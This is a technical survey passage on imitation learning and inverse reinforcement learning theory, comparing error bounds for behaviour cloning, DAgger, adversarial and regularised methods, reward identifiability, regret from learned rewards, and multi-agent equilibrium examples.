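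Retraining a policy changes the states it visits, so a policy that fits the states collected so far might fail on the ones it visits next. DAgger addresses this by training with a no-regret algorithm, in which each round's loss is the policy's error on the states visited in that round. If some policy in the class imitates the expert well on all the collected states, the average loss also becomes small, so at least one round's policy has a small error on the states it visits itself.

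A small error on the learner's own states is still not enough if one mistake can ruin the episode. The relevant quantity is the expert's advantage function, A_E(s, a) = Q_E(s, a) − V_E(s), which is the change in expected return from taking action a once and then letting the expert act. A problem is u-recoverable if

|A_E(s, a)| ≤ u

for every state, action and step. A missed motorway exit may cost five minutes, however long the journey. If a mistake can cause a crash that ends the trip, u can be as large as the order of H.

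Let ε now be the average disagreement over the learner's own states. By the version of the lemma that averages over those states, each disagreement with a deterministic expert costs at most u. The H steps together give

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ εuH

Recoverability does not protect behaviour cloning in the same way. In the main-road example, the expert could return from a side street in one step, but the clone's training data contains no examples of the expert doing so.

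The table compares the three bounds for H = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, ignoring constants. With rewards between −1 and 1, returns range from −100 to 100.

| Method | Needs besides demonstrations | Meaning of ε | Bound | Size here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nothing | Disagreement on the expert's states | εH² | 10 |
| Worst-case reward game | Environment or simulator | Largest shortfall per step under any reward in the class | εH | 0.1 |
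| DAgger | Environment and queryable expert | Disagreement on the learner's states | εuH | 0.5 |

If the horizon doubles to 200, the bounds become 40, 0.2 and 1. If u were as large as H, DAgger's bound would equal cloning's. The table does not rank the methods by how much data and computation they need, because an error of 0.001 means something different in each row and may be much harder to reach in one row than in another.

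### When cloning avoids the quadratic bound

The bound εH² takes the error per step as given. Someone planning a project usually wants to know how many demonstrations to collect, and that number can grow much more slowly with the horizon. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual maximum-likelihood fit, whereas much of the earlier theory counted wrong actions.

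Suppose the expert is deterministic, and let q be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. They produce the same episode until their first disagreement, so q is the same whichever one is acting. If the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and R, the gap between the expert's value and the clone's is at most R·q.

The logarithmic loss controls q directly. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class Π of candidate policies that contains the expert's. After n demonstrated episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

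J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon does not appear in this formula. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 episodes guarantee a gap of at most 1% of R, regardless of episode length.

This is consistent with the main-road example. The clone's error there was 0.001 per step, so it left the road on 9.5% of its hundred-step trips and would do so more often on longer ones. But if the same driving rule applies at every step, longer demonstrations also give more evidence about the rule. The error per step can then fall as the horizon grows, keeping q about the same.

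The result depends on several conditions:

- If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H, and the gap grows linearly with the horizon.
- The size of the policy class must not grow with the horizon. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H and the quadratic dependence returns. Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2020 that no method limited to a log can avoid it in that case.
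- The expert must be deterministic. With an expert who randomises, the main term of the bound becomes √(σ² log|Π| / n), so halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected return. It can be as large as R², so with R = H the required number of demonstrations may again grow with H². Recoverability helps because it implies σ² ≤ u²H. For H = 100 and u = 5, this lowers the limit on σ² from 10,000 to 2,500.

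Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert does not help in general. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner has a gap of order H/n for some reward, even if it can query the expert and one mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1. Querying helps when the policy has separate rules for each step. It can also help when the expert's first move is very complicated but the correction after a wrong move is simple, because the learner can skip the first move and learn the correction. In another example, a state that the expert never visits reveals which policy the expert is using. A learner that deliberately visits that state can identify the policy almost at once, but neither cloning nor DAgger does so.

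Foster and colleagues trained clones on episodes of different lengths and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1. As episodes got longer, the clone's shortfall hardly changed in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and fell slightly in the Atari game Beamrider. Both tests meet the theory's condition of a deterministic expert, since these experts always played their mean or most probable action.

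The shortfall did grow with the horizon in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert network, which had to be more complex for longer sequences. A measure based on the size of the network's weights supports this explanation, since it rose sharply with the horizon in the bracket task and much less in a simple driving game, where the shortfall also grew only mildly. However, the measure is only a rough proxy for the size of a policy class.

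### Assuming a simple environment

Foster and colleagues' bound requires a policy class that is small but contains the expert's policy. Moulin and colleagues doubt that such a class exists for many sources of demonstrations, including people, and make an assumption about the environment instead. They assume that for every policy π, the function Q_π is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. The expert's policy can then be arbitrarily complicated and may depend on earlier events in the episode.

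The SPOIL algorithm needs only a log of the expert's states and actions. It uses the version of the performance difference lemma that averages over the expert's states. Q_π is unknown, so a critic picks the function in the allowed class that gives the largest gap in value between the expert's recorded actions and the learner's. The learner then multiplies the probability of each action by e^{ηQ(s,a)}, where η sets the step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The critic and learner alternate these updates. If the gap is small for the worst function in the class, it is also small for the true Q_π. This resembles the game against a worst-case reward, except that no policy has to run in the environment.

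The number of demonstrations needed to reach a gap of ε grows as d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) and does not depend on the complexity of the expert. If Q_π belongs to a more general class of functions, the dependence on ε worsens to 1/ε⁴.

To test this, Moulin and colleagues generated an environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features. One expert used a policy with seven parameters, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate it. SPOIL performed well with both. Cloning did much worse when it had to search the class of neural networks, even though that class contained the expert. They chose the environment to suit SPOIL, and they acknowledge that cloning should do better where the policy class is simpler than the environment. In three standard control tasks, a neural-network version of SPOIL did better than cloning and about as well as IQ-Learn, an established method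 that also learns Q-functions from demonstrations.

The assumption is hard to check in practice because it concerns the value of every policy, including policies nobody has run, and a log from one expert provides little evidence about those.

### Faster rates with little variance or with regularisation

Chance affects how much a learner can infer from each demonstration. If the expert's return varies widely between episodes, a few episodes give only a rough idea of its value. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, make this dependence explicit. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, plays the game against a worst-case reward while learning a model of the environment from its own episodes. With the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations it needs is of the order

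(σ_E²/ε² + 1/ε) · log N_R

where N_R measures the size of the reward class and σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in it. "Second-order" refers to this use of the variance. For a gap of ε = 0.01, the factor in brackets is 2,600 at the highest possible variance, 0.25, and only 100 when the return never varies. Li and colleagues also prove that no imitation method can avoid the dependence on σ_E²/ε² in general.

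Randomness in the environment affects MB-AIL more than cloning. Suppose a driver always makes the same choice at each junction but meets unpredictable traffic. Cloning can still learn at the faster rate, with demonstrations growing as 1/ε, because traffic does not obscure the driver's choices. MB-AIL has to match how often the driver reaches each state, which depends on traffic, so the number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/ε². However, MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations when the reward class is small. If only one reward is possible, it needs none, since the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning.

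Li and colleagues compared methods on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, using 64 expert episodes per task and three random seeds. The table shows average returns. GAIL and OPT-AIL are earlier methods that also learn a reward adversarially.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
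| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

Cloning reached only 58% of the expert's return in Walker2d, where Foster and colleagues found that cloning's shortfall hardly depended on the horizon. The two findings are compatible because a large shortfall need not grow with the horizon. On Humanoid, the most complex body, cloning reached 6% and MB-AIL 99%. Only three seeds were used, but the difference between the methods is far larger than the variation between seeds.

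Regularisation, which adds penalties to the objective to stabilise training, is another way to reach the faster rate. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, penalise large rewards with strength α and departures from a reference policy with strength τ. With N demonstrations and K training episodes in the environment, their bound on the gap is of order 1/K + 1/N, even if the expert randomises. Reaching a gap of 0.01 would then take on the order of 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and the complexity of the function classes.

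However, the bound applies to the regularised gap, which includes the penalties. Zhou and colleagues say that it does not carry over directly to the ordinary value gap. Their definitions imply that the ordinary gap can be larger by up to αH/2 plus τ times the expert's total divergence from the reference policy. With H = 100 and α = 0.1, the first term alone is 5. Shrinking α in proportion to ε would make that term negligible, but the bound on the number of demonstrations contains a factor of 1/(αε), so the bound would return to order 1/ε². The result helps to explain why regularised methods train efficiently, but it does not show that matching the expert's value takes fewer demonstrations.

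### Joint policies for several agents

As long as everyone obeys, a mediator acts as a single decision-maker, so these methods extend to it with little change. Tang and colleagues apply the single-agent bound to each agent's reward rᵢ in turn. If a cloned mediator has an average error of ε on the expert's states, the largest gap over the agents therefore satisfies

maxᵢ [ Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ) ] ≤ O(εH²)

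where O(·) hides constants. This is their Theorem 4.6. For the game against a worst-case reward, Theorem 4.7 gives O(εH) if the per-step shortfall is at most ε under every reward in F. Tang and colleagues describe this version for agents who all share the same reward, although the proof only requires that F contain each agent's own reward.

Here ε is the error in the joint recommendation, which is harder to keep small than the error for one driver. If a planner with ten cars gives each driver the wrong instruction with probability 0.001, the joint recommendation may be wrong with probability 0.01. For H = 100, εH² is then 100, which is half the range of possible returns, so the cloning bound is almost uninformative. The corresponding figure for the reward game is 1 if its per-step shortfall is also 0.01.

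The large number of joint actions matters less than it might seem, because Foster and colleagues' bound depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. Ten cars with three possible turns each have 59,049 joint actions, but for a planner with one fixed recommendation per state, that logarithm is the number of states times 10 · log 3. With the number of states fixed, it grows only in proportion to the number of cars. The number of states may grow much faster, since a full description of traffic includes the position of every car. The faster rate for deterministic experts also doesn't apply to a mediator that randomises, as the traffic light does.

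DAgger's bound also applies if the expert mediator can label the states that the learned mediator reaches. An error of ε on those states gives every agent a value gap of at most εuH, provided no joint action changes any agent's expected return by more than u when the expert resumes control afterward. To bound regret, Tang and colleagues need a stronger version of this recoverability condition, in which the limit u also holds while one agent keeps deviating from the expert's recommendations.

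## Recovering a reward function and planning with it

Matching the expert's value does not require knowing the reward. But according to Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recovering the reward helps explain the expert's choices, and the recovered reward can be used to train agents for a changed environment. How well it serves these purposes depends on how far the demonstrations narrow it down and how much a policy loses when trained on a slightly wrong reward.

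### Many rewards for one behaviour

As noted earlier, a reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, produces less obvious alternatives. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add the drop in potential to the reward for each step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − Φ(s′)

Over a whole trip, the added terms cancel except for the potential at the start minus the potential at the end. Suppose Φ is the distance to the destination in kilometres, so a driver gains a point for each kilometre nearer and loses one for each kilometre further away. A driver who starts 12 km away collects 12 extra points on any completed trip, whichever route they take. The ranking of routes stays the same, so it is impossible to tell from a log of route choices whether drivers care about these points.

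This ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the demonstrations took place, because it raises or lowers the value of all policies equally, but it does matter if the environment changes. For example, a driver reaches a junction where turning left leads to a bridge that takes 10 minutes to cross and turning right leads to a tunnel that takes 14. The true reward is minus the crossing time. A shaped version gives −4 for turning right and 0 for turning left or for crossing. Both versions make the tunnel 4 points worse than the bridge, so both explain why the driver turns left.

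Suppose the city rebuilds the junction so that left leads to the tunnel and right to the bridge. A planner with the true reward turns right. The shaped reward still subtracts 4 for turning right, so a planner that uses it turns left and loses four minutes.

### The set of feasible rewards

One response to the ambiguity is to look for all the feasible rewards, meaning those under which the expert's policy is optimal from every state and at every step. Ng and Russell introduced this set implicitly in 2000, and Metelli and others defined it explicitly in 2021.

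The set has a simple form. Let W_h(s) be any function of the state and the step number h, with W_{H+1} = 0, and let B_h(s, a) be any function that is never negative. A reward is feasible if and only if it can be written as

r_h(s, a) = W_h(s) − E[ W_{h+1}(s′) | s, a ] − B_h(s, a) · 1{the expert never takes a in s at step h}

where 1{…} equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The two W terms are potential shaping, and B is a penalty for actions that the expert avoids. On average, an episode that starts in s₁ earns W₁(s₁) minus whatever penalties the agent collects. The expert collects none, so nobody can do better. In the other direction, any feasible reward fits the formula if W is the expert's value function and B is the loss from taking a once and then following the expert.

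The true reward is in the feasible set if the expert is optimal, but so is the zero reward, with W = B = 0. Choosing a feasible reward therefore guarantees only that the expert is optimal under that reward. A policy trained on it may behave quite differently from the expert and do badly under the true reward.

The formula also depends on whether the expert ever takes an action, not how often. If a driver mistakenly takes a bad turning once in a hundred trips, every feasible reward has to make that turning as good as the usual one. Real demonstrators make mistakes, so practical methods usually replace the assumption of strict optimality with a model of noisy choice.

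### What it costs to estimate the set

Metelli and colleagues measure the error of an estimated set of rewards by its Hausdorff distance from the true feasible set. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any state, action and step. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other. When it is at most ε, every feasible reward is within ε of a reward in the estimate, and the estimate contains no reward more than ε from a feasible one.

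Their learner can pick any state, action and step, and it then sees a random next state and the action the expert would take. To get within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, any method needs a number of such samples of at least the order of

(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Sampling every combination equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about four billion samples. If the expert is deterministic, one query per state and step reveals its policy, so nearly all of these samples go into learning where each action leads.

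The estimate improves smoothly as the learner's model of the environment improves, but only when the rewards are unrestricted apart from their range. Metelli and colleagues show that three common restrictions break this property: requiring the reward to depend only on the state, requiring it to be the same at every step, and requiring every suboptimal action to be worse by a fixed margin. For the state-only case, suppose the expert's action leads to a park 51% of the time and to a car park otherwise, while the alternative leads to each 50% of the time. The expert must then like the park at least as much as the car park. If the learner estimates the 51% as 49%, it concludes the opposite. A reward of 1 for the park and −1 for the car park is feasible under the true probabilities, but the nearest reward feasible under the estimate gives 0 to both, so the distance between them is 1 however close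 the true and estimated probabilities are to one half.

A learner with only a log knows less about which rewards are feasible, because feasibility depends on what the expert would do in states that the log doesn't show. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work from 2024 that approximates the feasible set with a subset and a superset, and shows that these are the tightest that can be learned in this setting. Rewards in the subset are certainly feasible and rewards outside the superset certainly aren't, but the log isn't enough to determine whether those in between are feasible.

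Another approach learns a mapping that turns each choice of value and advantage functions into a reward. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports Zhao and colleagues' upper bound of order H⁴S²C\*/ε² for learning this mapping from a log. C\* is a concentrability coefficient, which is large when the log rarely contains the states that matter for the comparison. If one of these states appears in the log a hundred times less often than required, the bound is a hundred times higher.

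### Watching the same person in several tasks

Demonstrations of different tasks can remove the ambiguity, while more demonstrations of the same task do not. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh assume that a person acts optimally for the sum of two rewards, θ(s) and R(s). The first stays the same in every task, such as a driver's courtesy towards pedestrians. The second is specific to the task and known to the learner, such as a bonus for parking successfully.

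If two versions of θ lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, they can differ only by a constant added to every state, and this difference has no practical consequences. Potential shaping is no longer a problem, because a shaped reward predicts the wrong behaviour in some other environment, as it did at the rebuilt junction.

When the learner may design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each task, the learner sets a bonus R(s) for every state. The person starts in a random state s and can either stay there forever or move to a reference state worth zero. If they stay, θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. The learner then adjusts R(s) for the next task. Each task halves the range of possible values of θ(s) for all states at once, because the demonstration shows what the person would do from each starting state. If θ(s) lies between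 −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01 in every state. The number of tasks needed to find it to within ε grows as log(1/ε).

Few people can have their circumstances rearranged this freely, so Amin and colleagues also study tasks that the learner does not choose. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of values of θ that are still possible and acts on its centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and shrinks it. When θ has d unknown components, each between −1 and 1, the number of corrections is at most

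2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this is about 1,065, no matter how many tasks follow. Some sequences of tasks force any learner to make at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) mistakes, so the best possible dependence on d is between linear and quadratic.

This bound limits mistakes but does not guarantee that the learner ever finds θ. If the same task recurs every day, the learner copies the first demonstration and makes no further mistakes, but it learns nothing more about what the person wants. If an unfamiliar task arrives, the learner may need correcting again. Good performance so far is therefore weak evidence that the learner knows the reward.

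In a case between these two, the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the bonuses. The learner can identify θ if different policies lead to sufficiently varied states. If all policies visit the same states equally often, the learner can infer nothing about θ from the person's behaviour, whatever the bonuses.

All of these results assume that the person's demonstrations are optimal. Rewards inferred from people who make systematic errors raise separate problems.

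### From reward error to policy regret

Suppose a learner chooses a single reward r̂ and trains a policy π̂ that is optimal under it. Let Ĵ(π) be the value of a policy π under r̂, and J(π) its value under the true reward r. Regret here means the single-agent shortfall J(π\*) − J(π̂), where π\* is optimal under r.

If r̂ is within ε of r in every state and action, the two values of any policy differ by at most ε per step, or εH in total. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π\*) and Ĵ(π̂) splits the regret into three parts:

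J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*) ] + [ Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ]

The outer brackets are at most εH each. The middle bracket is at most zero, since π̂ is optimal under r̂. Hence

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2εH

With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy loses at most 2 units of reward out of a possible 100. The factor of two is necessary because r̂ can be ε too low at each step of the best route and ε too high at each step of a worse one.

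The bound grows linearly with the horizon, unlike the general bound for behaviour cloning. The planner computes the consequences of each action, so a small error in the reward doesn't lead it into states its plan doesn't cover. This requires a correct model of the environment. If the planner misses the optimum under r̂ by η, the bound becomes 2εH + η.

In an unchanged environment, the recovered reward also only needs to be close to some shaped version of r, because shaping preserves the differences in return between policies. But the error must be small for every state and action, which is a much stronger requirement than a low average error on a dataset.

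### When the error is small only on average

Take a single choice between two actions with true rewards of 0.5 and 0. The data show the first action 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The learner rates the first action correctly but misjudges the second as worth 1. Its average error over the data is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

A planner that uses these ratings always takes the second action and earns 0 instead of 0.5, so its regret is 0.5. If every action's rating had been off by only 0.01, the regret would have been at most 0.02.

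The planner's search for high reward causes the damage. The second action makes up only 1% of the data, so a large error in its estimated reward has little effect on the average error. But the planner picks the action with the highest estimated reward, so if the error makes the second action look best, the planner will take it every time.

Let D(s, a) be the share of the data that shows action a in state s, and let ε be the average error under these shares. Suppose π\* takes each action in each state at most C\* times as often as the data show it, and π̂ does so at most Ĉ times as often. The outer brackets of the split above are then at most C\*εH and ĈεH, so

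J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (C\* + Ĉ) · εH

In the example, C\* is about 1.01 and Ĉ is 100, so the bound is about 1.01. Demonstrations from a good expert help keep C\* small, because the expert goes where the best policy goes. They don't limit Ĉ, which depends on how the errors change where the planner's policy goes, and nobody knows that before training the policy.

If every action in every state makes up at least a share d of the data, both coefficients are at most 1/d, and the regret is at most 2εH/d. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret for a fixed dataset that covers every action in every state. With the 99% and 1% shares above, the planner chooses correctly whenever the average error is below 0.005. Ranking the second action first requires a combined error of at least 0.5, which adds least to the average when it all falls on the rare action, where it contributes 0.01 × 0.5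 = 0.005.

However, no single error level is safe for all datasets. For any ε, if the second action makes up a share ε of the data and is rated as 1, the average error is ε but the regret is still 0.5. We can therefore infer little about regret from a test error of 0.001 unless we also know how often the data include the actions a planner might choose. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, is about this mismatch between error and regret.

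### Staying close to the data, or hedging across rewards

A common precaution is to penalise the planner for departing from a reference policy, often the one that produced the data. If the penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the best policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by e^{r̂/τ} and rescaled to sum to 1. The results below apply this formula to the two actions, with the 99% and 1% shares as the reference probabilities.

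| Penalty τ | Probability of the overrated action | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A strong penalty protects the planner from a wrong reward here because the reference policy was already good. But the penalty works by limiting how much the planner uses any reward, including a correct one. If the second action really were worth 1, the planner with τ = 0.25 would still take it only 7% of the time, giving up 0.47 of a possible improvement of about 0.5.

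In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) keep a set of candidate rewards instead of selecting one. The set contains rewards under which the expert does well, though not necessarily best. Their method, PAGAR, trains a policy against an opponent that searches this set for the reward under which the policy has the largest regret. To calculate the regret, the opponent uses a second policy's estimate of the best achievable value under that reward.

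Suppose there are two candidate reward functions. The true one assigns the two actions values of 0.5 and 0, and the mistaken one assigns them 0.5 and 1. A planner that takes the second action with probability p has a regret of 0.5p under the true reward and 0.5(1 − p) under the mistaken one. The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.5, where both equal 0.25. This is half the worst-case regret of always taking the same action, and the planner achieves it without identifying the true reward.

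Zhou and Li also give a condition that guarantees an acceptable result when the set of policies is finite. A reward is aligned with the task if it ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. If n policies are acceptable, they take the top n places under an aligned reward. So if at least one candidate reward is aligned, any policy that ranks in the top n under every candidate must be acceptable.

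The set is difficult to build because it may contain no aligned reward if it is too small, and no policy may do well under all of it if it is too large. Zhou and Li treat its size as a setting to adjust according to results, which requires a way to judge the results other than the demonstrations. In their experiments, PAGAR did better than standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changed after training.

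### Rewards in games with several agents

Accurate rewards would be especially useful to a mediator, because they could replace the expert's missing advice. Suppose r̂ᵢ is within ε of agent i's true reward for every agent, state and joint action. An agent's gain from a deviation is the difference between two values, and each of them changes by at most εH when r̂ replaces r. Writing R(σ, r) for regret under reward r gives

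R(σ, r) ≤ R(σ, r̂) + 2εH

A planner could then compute an equilibrium under r̂ and guarantee that no driver would gain more than 2εH by deviating, without knowing how the old planner would have responded to a deviation.

The rewards would not tell the planner which equilibrium to choose. In the convoy game, even the exact payoffs allow both the bridge and the tunnel. The demonstrations can settle this if the planner keeps the expert's recommendations in every state that the expert visited, and uses r̂ to choose recommendations elsewhere that make regret as small as possible. The expert's own advice is one of the options, so the new planner's regret under r̂ is no higher than the expert's. Switching between r and r̂ costs up to 2εH for each of the two planners, so

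R(σ, r) − R(σ_E, r) ≤ 4εH

The value gap is zero because nothing changes for obedient drivers. The obstacle is that the assumption about ε covers the states that only a deviating driver reaches.

Tang and colleagues give an example in which the recovered reward explains the expert perfectly but still produces a bad plan. In terms of the convoy game, the expert sends both drivers over the bridge, where each earns 1, although each would earn 2 if both took the tunnel. A learner infers that crossing together is worth 1 by either route. This reward fits the expert's behavior because neither driver would gain by leaving the other on the bridge. Under this reward, recommending all four combinations of routes equally often is also an equilibrium, because each driver expects 0.5 from either route. Under the true payoffs, this plan has the regret of 0.25 calculated earlier.

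This is why they ask for low regret under a whole class of rewards. A mediator doesn't know which of these rewards its drivers have, and low regret under one recovered reward doesn't guarantee low regret under the others.

Feasible sets leave the reward even more ambiguous in games than for a single agent. As Bergerault and colleagues report in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Freihaut and Ramponi showed that these sets may not even reveal whether a game is cooperative or competitive. For example, two drivers might each choose between a motorway and a back road. In a cooperative version, each driver earns one point for each of the two drivers on the motorway. In a competitive version, each earns a point for taking the motorway and loses a point if the other driver does, so their payoffs always add up to zero. Both drivers do best by taking the motorway in either version, so their choices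 don't reveal which game they are playing.

In both games, a driver gets one point more from the motorway than from the back road, whatever the other driver does. Drivers who respond to their own incentives therefore behave the same way in both games, however many times we observe them. But an authority that wants to raise the drivers' total payoff should encourage motorway driving in the cooperative game and has no reason to do so in the competitive one.

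### Choosing what to observe in a game

Bergerault and colleagues try to recover a reward that leads to good decisions against players who adapt, which is a weaker goal than recovering the true reward. They measure success by the Stackelberg shortfall, the leader's loss from committing to the wrong policy.

In their setting, a leader and a follower play the same single-step game repeatedly, and the leader commits to a policy in each round. The leader knows its own reward and has to learn the follower's, which is a weighted sum of d known features of the two players' actions. The follower knows the leader's policy μ and responds with some randomness. It chooses action b with probability proportional to

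exp( η · Σₐ μ(a) r₂(a, b) )

where r₂ is the follower's reward and η measures how sharply it favours better actions. This form of choice makes the follower's behaviour informative. If η = 1 and a driver takes the toll road 73% of the time and the side streets 27% of the time, the toll road is worth about log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more to that driver.

Observing the follower under one leader policy reveals only these differences, averaged over the leader's actions. If the follower has m actions, that gives m − 1 numbers, which can't determine d weights when d > m − 1. With two tolls and two routes, for example, a driver's reward has four entries, but watching drivers under one tolling policy gives only one number.

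Bergerault and colleagues prove that the missing information can matter for decisions, using two games that look the same under the observed policy. Their main application is wildlife protection, so suppose rangers patrol the north of a park with probability q and the south otherwise. A poacher chooses between two sites, and the rangers want the poacher to choose the first, where there is little to poach. The only records come from a period when q was 0.5 and the poacher was at each site half the time.

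Two kinds of poacher fit these records equally well. As northern patrols increase, one goes to the first site more often, with probability 1/(1 + e^{−η(q − 0.5)}), and the other goes there less often by the same amount. With η = 4, patrolling only the north brings the first kind to the desired site 88% of the time and the second kind only 12%. Keeping q at 0.5 gives 50% for both, 38 percentage points below the best policy for either. No other choice has a smaller worst-case shortfall, and more records from the same period would not help. The general lemma shows that such a pair of games exists for any single policy the leader might have used, with a minimum shortfall that depends only on η.

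The rangers could have distinguished the two kinds of poacher by changing their patrols for a while. The paper's algorithm does this systematically. After a warm-up phase, it repeatedly estimates the follower's weights by maximum likelihood, then commits to the policy for which the follower's response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It prioritizes uncertainty that would affect the follower's responses, and hence the leader's decisions.

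After K such interactions, the leader's shortfall is of order d/√K with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors and the other constants of the game. Four times as many interactions therefore halve it. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on K, because in some games every algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least

(R_max/44) · √(d/K)

where R_max is the largest absolute value of the leader's reward. This lower bound applies for d ≥ 32 and K ≥ 4d, provided that the follower's weights are allowed to be large enough.

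The warm-up can be much longer than these rates suggest. Its length grows with e^{2ηS}, where S now bounds the size of the follower's weights. This factor is about 7 when ηS = 1 and about 22,000 when ηS = 5. A follower who almost always picks the best action reveals little about how much worse the alternatives are. Bergerault and colleagues say the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but the guarantee assumes the full one.

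In a simulated anti-poaching game, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative on average over 50 random seeds. Some of those alternatives learned from samples of an equilibrium computed in advance. Others used the same kind of data as the method but had no strategy for collecting it, because the leader either chose a random policy at each step or kept one random policy throughout.

The result depends on a leader who can experiment and a follower who responds honestly each time. A poacher who realised that the patrols were experiments might act differently to mislead the rangers, which the model does not allow. Route planning fits the model even less well, since it involves many drivers and many steps. The paper lists learning in multi-step games as an open problem, because the learner would also need to decide which states to explore and to estimate rewards from whole trajectories.

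## Testing an imitated policy against deviations

As in the short-cut example, a learner can reproduce the whole log and still leave someone with a reason to disobey. Tang and colleagues give a small game in which the learner matches the log perfectly, yet the regret, or gain from disobeying, is as large as the game allows. Comparing the learner with the log cannot reveal the problem, because the learner and the expert differ only in a state that neither visits. Finding it requires a separate test that calculates how much an agent could earn by deviating.

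### A perfect copy with the largest possible regret

The game from Theorem 4.3 has two agents that share one reward. Each agent has three actions, and the pair (2, 1) means the first agent plays action 2 and the second plays action 1. Their choices matter only in the starting state s₀ and in s₁. After that, they move along one of two chains of states.

| State | Actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|
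| s₀ | (2, 1) | s₁ |
| s₀ | Any other pair | s₂ |
| s₁ | (2, 1) | s₃ |
| s₁ | (1, 1), or any pair that includes a 3 | s₄ |
| s₂, s₄, s₆, … | Any pair | The next even-numbered state |
| s₃, s₅, s₇, … | Any pair | The next odd-numbered state |

The argument does not use the two remaining pairs in s₁. The states s₃, s₅, s₇ and so on each give both agents a reward of 1, and all other states give 0. With a horizon of H = 10, agents who reach s₃ pass through the eight odd-numbered states from s₃ to s₁₇ and earn 8 each. Agents who go from s₀ to s₂ earn nothing.

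The expert recommends (1, 1) in s₀, so obedient agents move to s₂ and earn 0. In s₁, which they never reach, the expert would recommend (3, 3). If the first agent disobeys and plays 2 in s₀, the pair (2, 1) leads to s₁. There the second agent follows the expert and plays 3, so the agents move to s₄ whatever the first agent does, and the deviation gains nothing. The second agent can't reach s₁ by deviating alone, because every pair that starts with a 1 leads from s₀ to s₂. The expert's regret is therefore 0.

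The learner's advice differs from the expert's only in s₁, where the learner recommends (1, 1). Agents that follow the advice again pass through the even-numbered states from s₀ to s₁₈, spending a tenth of their steps in each. The two occupancy measures are identical, so the value gap is zero under every reward.

Suppose the first agent plays 2 in both s₀ and s₁, while the second agent follows the learner's policy and plays 1 in both. The pair (2, 1) takes them from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₃, and they earn 8. The learner's regret is 8 − 0 = 8. For a general horizon H, the regret is H − 2, the most that any agent can earn in this game.

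Tang and colleagues' Corollary 4.5 applies this to equilibria. Even if the expert is in a correlated equilibrium and the learner matches its value, the learner's policy can be only an approximate equilibrium, with an error of order H. Here the expert's regret and the value gap are both zero, but the learner's policy is no better than an 8-approximate equilibrium.

Because the agents share their reward, the deviation also earns the second agent 8. The expert had kept both agents on a path worth nothing, and the learner's mistake let them leave it. High regret therefore shows that an agent who finds the better path has good reason to stop following the recommendations, but not that anybody will be harmed.

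### A deviation that hurts the other player

Freihaut and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 uses an infinite-horizon zero-sum game, with discount factor γ, in which the other player does lose. The experts open with a particular pair of actions in s₀, which leads to s₂ and then to states worth 0 to both players. Any other opening leads to s₁, where each player has one safe action. If either player takes their safe action, both earn 0 from then on; otherwise, one player wins 1 and the other loses 1 at every later step.

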